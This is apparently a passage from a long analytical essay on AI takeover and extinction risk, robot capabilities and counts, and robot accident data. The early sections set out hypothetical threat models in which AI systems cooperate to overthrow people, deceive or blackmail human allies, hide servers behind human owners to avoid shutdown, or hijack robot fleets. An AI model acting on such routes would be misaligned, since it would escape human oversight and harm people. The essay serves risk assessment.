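Karnofsky assumes that the copies would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate, so his argument concerns only whether they could win. He admits that if people realised what was going on, they could attack the few places where most of the servers stood. The copies would therefore first need a base that was safe from shutdown, which is a large requirement. The argument still shows that "more intelligent than humans" is too narrow a requirement, because speed and numbers could also contribute to the overall advantage the machines would need.

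**Empathy and ethics.** A takeover does not require machines that lack empathy. Singer's demand that the machines lack good qualities confuses understanding what people feel with caring about it. A swindler needs to understand what people feel, so the engineers who teach robots to be sociable could make them better manipulators. A machine that did care about people might also take power for their supposed good, like the computer in the film *I, Robot*. Good values would make a takeover less likely if engineers could reliably instil them.

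**Independence from human labour.** An AI that ruled people could leave them at work in power stations and chip factories, so a takeover does not require robots that repair and reproduce themselves. Extinction usually does, because somebody or something has to keep the machines running after most people are dead. Here too, the condition is less strict than Singer made it. A machine that had no goal of surviving afterwards would need to run only until the final survivors died, and stored fuel and spare parts could perhaps be enough for that.

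The heating case may be an exception even to this, because the gases would go on warming the planet for centuries after the machines stopped working. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for that case omits survival without human maintainers, although the study's general list includes it.

A catastrophe might require fail-safes to fail for only a few hours, since one that worked the next day would be too late to help. For a takeover, every attempt to regain control would also have to fail, including attempts by people who had years to prepare.

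| Condition | Catastrophe | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to act against people | Not needed; bad code or a human order is enough | Needed for a revolt, but not for a gradual loss of control | Needed for a direct attack; after a takeover, indifference could be enough |
| An overall advantage over people in intelligence, speed or numbers | Not needed | Needed | Needed if machines are to do it by themselves |
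| Something physical to act through | Needed; existing weapons, vehicles or infrastructure would do | Needed; human helpers would do at first | Needed; probably robots for the last stage |
| Independence from human labour | Not needed | Not needed while people keep working | Needed until the last person dies, unless the damage continues by itself |
| Failure of the means to stop it | For as long as the harm takes | Permanently | Until it is too late for any survivors |

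A sceptic who shows that no robot can yet maintain a power station therefore has a strong argument against the risk of extinction, a weaker one against takeover and none against catastrophe. Conversely, people who fear AI sometimes mistake evidence that it could cause a catastrophe for evidence that it could kill everyone.

### People in place of robots

An AI could do a great deal without a body. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's head, Amodei, describes the powerful AI he expects as existing only on computers but able to direct people, order materials, and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Cold Takes suggests that such a system might win human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or sincerely promising to treat them better once it was in charge. Some allies could rent property and servers for it, and the authorities might not notice because a person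 would be the official owner.

By 2026, AI systems were already hiring and managing people for peaceful purposes. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, has put AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Luna, the agent that manages the shop, hired two full-time workers. According to SFist (2026), Luna did not tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss, but they still took the jobs.

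In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, fired a worker (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna had written the attendance policy but forgotten it, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up. Luna had also failed to schedule anyone for opening day. People at Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with the permits and acted as the legal employer.

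RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026 and by December was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor reports over 11,000 job advertisements there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was low and paid someone to bring more. Less work probably gets done than these numbers suggest. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter looked for jobs on the site soon after it opened and earned nothing.

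Some people will take instructions from software if it pays them, so an AI doesn't need a robot to move a parcel or staff a shop. The evidence doesn't show that they would do harmful work. The shop's employees sold candles and books, and a real company paid their wages. Anyone who asked workers to do something alarming would risk being reported to the police. But criminals have long used couriers who don't know what they are carrying, and a worker who sees only a small, innocent part of a job may have nothing to report.

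Human helpers would be least reliable when a takeover became obvious. They could quit, talk to journalists or change sides, and the more of them an AI used, the greater the chance that one would. Paying them would also work only while money could still buy things. Human extinction would kill the helpers too, so an AI could not count on them for the last stage of a plot to cause it.

Robots would also matter greatly to a ruler whom people refused to obey. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police officers who could disobey, and an army of robots would remove that check. Human helpers might be enough to gain power, but robots would make it far easier to keep power against the wishes of most people.

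An AI might build those robots or steal them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, told Rodriguez in an interview that a superintelligent AI would eventually be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world. He expects it would then pour resources into robotics, convert car factories and create a robot economy within months. He suggests that AI might coach unskilled human workers as an intermediate step. The speed is a guess, but it is plausible that people would first build the robots that later replace them.

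Stealing robots would be quicker than building them if enough capable ones already existed. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, by another RAND team (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that a single software update might one day put millions of robots in homes, streets and workplaces under the control of a hostile state or a rogue AI. The team thinks the danger depends heavily on what the robots can do. A hacked vacuum cleaner is a nuisance, while a hacked humanoid with skilled hands could do most of what a human intruder could. The team therefore favours specialised robots over general ones where specialised ones can do the job. In Singer's scenario the machines had to make their own bodies, but in this one customers might already have bought the robots that an AI would take over.

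### Losing control without a revolt

Singer's first condition does not apply if people give their power away. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could do this through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any AI scheming for power or any sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also need people to do the work. The researchers think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

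The economy is one example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and labour's share of output stayed close to 60% for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, the money would by default stop reaching workers, and businesses would have less reason to make things for them. A company could keep people in charge, but it would risk losing customers to a faster, cheaper rival that did not.

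Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can take less notice of its citizens. Culture has also depended on human survival. A belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them, but if AI systems produced and spread ideas among themselves, a belief could flourish while harming people.

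Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The process could stop at a state called relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. At worst, this could end in human extinction without anyone intending it.

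The main objection is that the argument does not explain how *everyone* would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this case in detail. If machines work without wages, all the income goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. A few politicians and company heads would still be in command. Their AI advisers could truthfully warn them if they were about to lose power, and the leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. On this view, the likely results are extreme concentration of power in human hands or, if the AI systems are misaligned, a more familiar kind of takeover. The essay's guess is that the remaining possibility, in which the AI systems do as they are told and all people still lose power, is about a tenth as likely as either. It adds that a slow danger leaves time to respond.

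A defender of the theory can answer that good advice does not always end an arms race. Two leaders may both know they are handing too much to machines and carry on because each fears the other will not stop. Nobody knows whether smarter advisers on every side would make such problems easier or harder to solve. Still, the objection seems right about who would lose power. Unless AI systems are misaligned, it is hard to see why the few people at the top would give up control.

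If most people's labour is no longer needed and their votes no longer count, they have lost nearly as much under a few hundred human owners as they would under machines. Whether owners or machines are in control matters more for choosing a remedy. If the owners remain in charge, the danger is people using machines to rule other people, and laws on ownership and government would do more to prevent this than research on the goals AI systems pursue.

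*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several gradual scenarios, including this one, assume AI keeps improving throughout. That assumption is also open to doubt, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and political order, which a society with failing institutions might not be able to supply. A collapse could then halt AI progress before people permanently lost control. This criticism does not apply to the comfortable version of the theory, in which the economy is thriving.

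Handing decisions to machines is not yet a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the machine, and may have something to replace it with. Andon Labs, for example, could replace Luna with a person tomorrow. The situation would be different if no one remembered how to run a shop, or if any shop with a human manager went bankrupt within a month. The owners would still have the right to take back control, but using it would put them out of business.

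## How capable and how numerous are robots now?

Robots could help machines take power, or do large-scale accidental harm, only if there were enough of them and they were good enough at physical work. In late 2026 the world has millions of robots, but most repeat a single task in a factory. Only tens of thousands are humanoids, the kind people picture in a robot revolt.

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 new ones during the year, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. China has around 2 million, about 4.5 times as many as second-placed Japan, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A typical industrial robot is an arm on a fixed base that welds the same joint on one car frame after another. *Where Autonomy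 Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do by themselves, leaves out most such machines because they have so little autonomy.

Robots that move around are less common. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, by the federation's count. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, the largest use. Amazon has over a million robotic units in its warehouses, though Rivière and Denain note that most of these have limited autonomy too.

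### Counting humanoids

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted over 13,000 shipments, according to Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure of 16,000, and IDC (2026) gives one of over 18,000.

The gap was wider in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three conflicting totals, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a fourth. Counterpoint Research (2026) and TechNode also give figures for the two largest makers, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree.

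| Who counted, January to June 2026 | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – |

IDC has a higher total than Counterpoint but a lower figure for AgiBot, so the two are probably not counting the same machines. Counts differ partly because some exclude robots that never reach a customer. A Morgan Stanley forecast covered by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) includes only external sales, which leaves out prototypes, trial machines and robots that makers use themselves. Counts may also differ on whether to include robots on wheels, such as the two-armed machine launched in January by Galbot, which is third on Counterpoint's list. The Chinese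 alliance may have an interest in reporting a high number.

All the counts show the number rising fast. IDC's total for the half-year was more than five times that of a year earlier. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 from July to September, bringing its 2026 total to more than 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

Few of these humanoids do what most people would call work. IDC found that over 85% of those deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, guided tours and data collection, in which people use robots to record movements for training other robots. Counterpoint found that entertainment, data production and research still made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. So roughly 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.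 At the 2025 rate, factories would install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period.

TechNode gives a very different breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70%. The two breakdowns could be compatible if "commercial" includes hiring out robots to dance at events, where AgiBot's smaller models are popular. Most of the growth between July and September came from theme parks, shops and public venues.

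### How a program moves a robot

Engineers traditionally write separate code for each task, which works well when every part arrives in the same place. For work that varies, most leading companies now use a model that has learned from examples. A common type, the vision-language-action model, receives the latest camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a short series of movements for the arms and grippers. The motors carry these out, the cameras send new images, and the model produces the next series, until the cup is in the sink or somebody stops the robot.

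Robot makers usually start with a model already trained on a vast number of images and texts, so it can recognise objects such as cups. People then steer a robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. Training adjusts the model until its movements resemble the recorded ones. A robot that only imitates can easily fail to recover from a mistake, because the demonstrators seldom made the same one. Trial and error helps. The robot, or a simulated copy, attempts the task many times, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. This works especially well for walking, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage.

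Companies hope to train one model for many tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence as a "steerable generalist". There is some evidence that broad training helps. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison between specialist models, each trained on only one task, and a broadly trained model that the institute had then tuned. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task.

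In autumn 2026 the general language models behind chatbots became serious competitors to these dedicated robot models. They usually control a robot by writing and running code. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in September. By the fifth attempt, it had painted an impressive copy. The language model does not have to be running when the robot moves. *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a team that used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for a two-armed robot, then ran them without the model. The programs succeeded in 92% of attempts at eight tasks.

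### What the tests of 2026 found

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. But the models' 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher left only five dishes in the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

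Real robots are harder to control because objects slip and motors are imprecise. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using a pair of physical arms, and repeats each task 30 times. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

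In another test on real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, calculates that the best system would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued. At the slower pace of the past two years, it calculates, the best system would finish about a quarter, still more than double the current rate. The faster forecast is shaky because much of the recent jump came from two models that appeared within eight days of each other.

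Success rates also don't show how often a robot needs help. *Introducing PhAIL* is unusual in measuring this. Four vision-language-action models took turns controlling the same arm as it moved items from one box to another, and the supervisor did not know which model was running. By April 2026, the best of the four worked at about 5% of a person's speed, and the average time before someone had to step in was about four minutes.

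Small error rates matter because most useful jobs have many steps. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. This is one reason a convincing video of a robot picking up a cup is weak evidence that it could run a kitchen. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and working a till.

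Robots are much more reliable when engineers choose the task and the setting to suit them. Rivière and Denain describe laundry robots from the company DYNA that folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable standard. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, works at over 99% reliability and apparently faster than a person, though neither machine could do the other's job.

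### Hands or software?

Roboticists disagree about what is holding robots back. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that current training methods will not teach humanoid robots to use their hands well. People handle objects largely by touch, using thousands of sensors in the skin of each hand, and someone with numb fingertips struggles to light a match. Most robot hands have little or no sense of touch. Companies also train robots mainly on video and recorded movements, which do not capture what the fingers felt. Brooks pointed out that engineers spent decades learning to record sound and images before computers learned from them, and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

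Others think the main limit is the software, which is improving fast. XDOF's results support them. Both versions of Astra attempted the same 16 tasks, so the doubling in two months must have come mostly from the model rather than better hands. A lack of touch should also hurt most with flexible things such as ropes and T-shirts. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but then the leading system's odds of beating a rival on them rose 21-fold in three months. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but it cannot confirm this from public results.

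Remote control is another way to separate the two explanations. When a person steers a robot, the person supplies the skill, so any task they can do through the robot is possible with its present hardware. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that over 250 Unitree humanoids are doing paid work, mainly carrying light boxes, and that people steer most of them. Better software could therefore replace the person for carrying light boxes without any change to the robot's hands.

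That doesn't settle the matter for finer work. A Physical Intelligence robot has opened a lock with a key without any force sensing, which shows that touch is not strictly necessary. But it took about five times as long as a person, and the company's robots succeeded in only around 52% of attempts at similarly difficult tasks. Brooks could reasonably reply that the lack of touch explains the slowness and the failures. The evidence as of 2026 counts against the strong claim that robots cannot become dexterous without touch, but it doesn't show whether they can become fast and reliable without it.

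Brooks's complaint about missing data has held up better. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places that were not in the training data. Most demonstrations take place in the setting where the robot learned the task, though Physical Intelligence's robots have folded laundry and tidied in unfamiliar homes. One robotics executive told Chan that collecting enough varied data could take years. Companies buy many humanoids just to produce training data, which suggests that much of the industry agrees that data is lacking.

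### Batteries, heat, wear and price

Even a robot with perfect software would have to stop often to recharge. Rivière and Denain estimate that the best four-legged robots run for two hours per charge. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

A robot's motors can overheat before its battery runs out. Early G1s could hold 2 or 3 kg with bent arms for only two or three minutes before overheating, and then needed about half an hour to recover. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that current G1s can carry 5 kg for 10 to 15 minutes and then need 5 to 10 minutes to cool. With its arms stretched out, a G1 can hold that weight for about a minute.

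The price of a G1 has fallen from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months, and some buyers pay less than $20,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that it can move boxes for less than the $30 an hour that a human worker costs, even assuming that it lasts two years, that its service contract costs more than is usual for industrial machines, and that a person steers it the whole time. Their calculation covers one undemanding job, in which the robot can try again after a failure.

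Other humanoids cost from under $6,000 to $130,000. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that they remain fragile and expensive to make, and that they depend on highly structured surroundings. Prices will probably fall further as production grows, and could fall much faster if robots ever build robots.

### Would the robots get stuck against walls?

Navigation is now the most mature robot skill, according to Rivière and Denain, because an error of 10 cm rarely matters when crossing a room but ruins an attempt to pick up a glass. Driverless taxis carry passengers, thousands of driverless trucks haul ore from remote mines, and robots deliver meals in several cities. The cartoonist Randall Munroe once joked that a robot revolt would end quickly because most of the robots would get stuck against walls. That description is now out of date, although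 delivery robots do still get stuck occasionally, sometimes in the middle of the road.

A modern humanoid trying to leave a building would probably find the door but have more trouble opening it. Robots have opened doors and used lifts in research settings, but those that used lifts took at least five times as long as a person, and few have had to work in an unfamiliar building. Once outside, a robot would soon need charging. Most of the 5 million industrial robots could not leave at all because they are fixed in place. Armed military machines are a separate matter because they are designed to kill.

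Humanoids are also scarce. Manufacturers shipped about 51,000 to 56,000 in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, or roughly one for every 150,000 people, and many of those are in laboratories or on stages. Today's humanoids could not overpower or run a city. However, their software could improve far more quickly than their numbers grow. A G1 bought last year will never have strong arms, but a software update could let it do much more with the arms it has.

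## How much accidental harm do robots do?

Accidents are the only harm from robots that anyone can count. Robot accidents have killed one or two workers a year in the United States since the early 1990s. Waymo's driverless taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Humanoid robots have no comparable record yet, because most of the data date from before companies sold many of them.

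### Deaths at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then reading each description to check that a robot played a part. Layne thinks the true number is higher, because some descriptions gave too little detail and others may have used different words. An older figure from the same federal research institute, NIOSH, is 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Both counts average fewer than three deaths a year. By comparison, accidents with machines of all kinds killed roughly 770 American workers a year, according to a study of 1992 to 2010 cited by LexisNexis (2015).

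The number of deaths per year does not seem to have changed much since Layne's study. The *Accident Search Results* database of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, lists 20 investigated accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine people died, one of natural causes. The other eight deaths come to about 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's average, although the database is not a complete count. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000 over roughly the period Layne studied. If the trend in American factories was at all similar, the risk per robot fell a lot.

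At least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne studied happened during maintenance, often while the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The robot was mounted in a fixed position in 34 of the 41 cases. In 32 of the 41, it hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power.

These numbers reflect how factory robots work. An ordinary industrial arm can't detect a person. It follows a programmed path with enough force to move heavy parts, and it applies that force to whatever is in the way, so engineers put it in a cage. The danger comes when somebody goes in for a good reason while the machine is still on. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. Another had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. In the first American case, in 1979, an arm that fetched parts struck and killed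 a worker, then kept running, and nobody found the body for half an hour.

Even people who know a robot well can misjudge it. CDC (1985) describes an early death at a site where the back of a moving robot could crush someone against a fixed pole. Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have noticed the hazard, presumably because they were watching the arm. The barrier around the robot was also better at stopping people from wandering in than from entering on purpose. For traditional robots, Layne recommends respecting the cage, and shutting the power off completely and locking it off before anyone goes in.

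### Injuries in factories and operating theatres

Non-fatal injuries are much more common than deaths, and most are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in the records of the state insurer, which covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Six people were permanently unable to work, and one died. About a fifth of the claims were for strains, such as from lifting robot parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips, so many of these "robot-related" injuries happened without a robot touching the worker.

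Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped. This is plausible, but the study was not designed to separate the effect of the standards from that of other changes in Ohio's factories.

Severe injuries are rarer. Sanders and colleagues examined 77 severe accidents that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022 in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. They recommend sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to prevent finger amputations in particular. South Korea, which uses robots heavily, recorded 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

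Surgical robots have a larger reported toll. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues reviewed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 and found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, or about 83 per 100,000 operations. The problems included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients, electrical sparks and unintended movements. A report does not establish that the robot was to blame, since patients also die in conventional surgery, and hospitals do not report everything that goes wrong. These robots also have very little autonomy, because a surgeon steers the instruments throughout, so their record is better evidence of the risks of complicated tools than of machines that act by themselves.

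### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless cars are heavy, fast and surrounded by people with no safety training. They therefore provide the best evidence of what happens when strong machines work in public without a safety cage.

The largest dataset comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same cities and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human figures for the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

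| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes, which makes sense because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

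Waymo has an interest in these results, but federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. Its researchers also published earlier versions in a peer-reviewed journal, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction in that version was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

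*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of Waymo's cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars with modern driver-assistance systems. Because the two figures are so close, the age of the vehicle explains very little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

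The data on deaths are weaker. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have three or four over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven, so one crash more or less would change the result considerably. The figures also come from a single company whose cars keep to city roads that it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out. They show that a robot can be safer among people than the human it replaces after years of work on one task, but not that a robot doing another task will be.

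### When robots leave their cages

Of the claims in which Suresh and colleagues could tell whether the robot had a cage, 336 involved a robot without one and 150 involved a robot with one. These counts don't prove that cages prevent injuries, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near each kind of robot. But without a cage, safety depends on the robot detecting people, so a failure to detect someone is as dangerous as an open gate on a caged robot.

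Humanoid makers are now attempting this. Earlier versions of Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, could not detect people nearby, and at one car-parts factory the robot worked behind a plexiglass barrier. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes its successor, Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September. The new robot uses cameras and other sensors to check continuously for people, and it steps aside, stands still or sits down depending on where someone is. Because it can lift 50 pounds repeatedly, the safety of people nearby depends heavily on those sensors.

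In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in learning from their failures. iMerit prepares data for training AI, so Cass has a commercial reason to say that robots need more of it. Still, a home with children, pets and half-hidden objects is much less predictable than a factory aisle.

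Newer robots, which are controlled by learned models, can also go wrong in new ways. An arm that repeats one path can hurt people only along that path, so an engineer can draw a line on the floor around it. A robot with a learned model moves differently in every scene, and nobody can list all its movements beforehand. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because its model doesn't represent what will happen next. They also cite several reports of injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Ohio's claims fell, but those figures stop in 2020, before the current generation of robots, so both findings may be right.

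### The robot that falls over

Walking robots have another hazard that fixed arms don't. Consider a humanoid with a mass of 70 kg, about the same as an adult. If it collapses, its centre of mass might drop by 0.8 m. The energy released is the mass times the strength of gravity times the drop:

70 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 550 joules.

A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 8 m would land with the same energy. A person standing next to the robot would not absorb all of that energy, because the floor and the robot's joints would take some, but a small child underneath could easily be killed.

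Cutting the power makes a fixed robot arm safer, because its brakes hold it in place. But a humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit uses a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, and only then cuts the power. Sitting down first also helps, because the robot then has less far to fall.

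This solution requires a working controller and battery. If the fault is in the balancing software, keeping the motors on may make things worse. The only reliable protection in that case is to keep people at a distance, which is impossible when the robot's job is to hand them things or lift them out of bed.

### What the safety standards limit

Standards for robots that share space with people mostly limit speed, distance and force. A slower robot can work closer to people. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm about 0.3 m. The arm must therefore start to react when they are at least 1.1 m apart, plus a margin for sensor errors.

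If the task requires contact, engineers instead limit how hard the robot can press or strike, with lower limits for sensitive body parts such as the face. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, the 2025 edition of the main industrial standard includes these force and pressure limits, which come from an earlier document.

China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half strolling pace, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed a 70 kg robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a sixtieth of what it would release by falling over. A speed limit is worth having, but it does little about the danger of falls, which is distinctive to robots that have to balance.

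The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard to deal with that danger, ISO 25785-1, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover the danger because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry. The new standard would apply only in workplaces that keep the public out. It would also exclude robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, which may include many of the Unitree humanoids now doing paid work under remote control.

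For homes and shops, ISO's revised standard on service robots is closer to completion and does cover physical contact with people. Another international standard, for legged robots, came out around the start of September. The tests described in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) measure how well these robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, so a robot could pass them and still be dangerous to stand next to. Companies may therefore put humanoids among people before there is an agreed test of whether they are safe there. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that standards lag behind the technology.

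### Could accidents add up to a catastrophe?

The record so far justifies the caution people already show around forklifts and table saws. It does not support extrapolating to a disaster, because one robot accident does not normally make another more likely.

As an invented example, if a million household robots each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone, they would cause an average of one death a year. If the accidents were independent, the chance of ten or more deaths in the same year would be about one in nine million, and a catastrophe would be effectively impossible. Ten million such robots would cause about ten deaths a year, usually in different homes on different days.

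Suppose instead that the million robots never fail separately, but each year has a one-in-a-million chance of a software update that makes every robot kill someone. The average is still one death a year, but nearly every year has none, and one year in a million has a million. After a decade, the first fleet would probably have killed about ten people and the second nobody. The second would look safer, although only it could cause a catastrophe. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence against a shared fault.

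A single software fault can affect thousands of robots. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis because their software could not recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, and several had driven into them. Every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It was the company's second recall in two months. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the earlier fault had let cars drive through flooded roads. The excellent averages in Waymo's safety data did not rule out either fault, and the main comparison excludes freeways.

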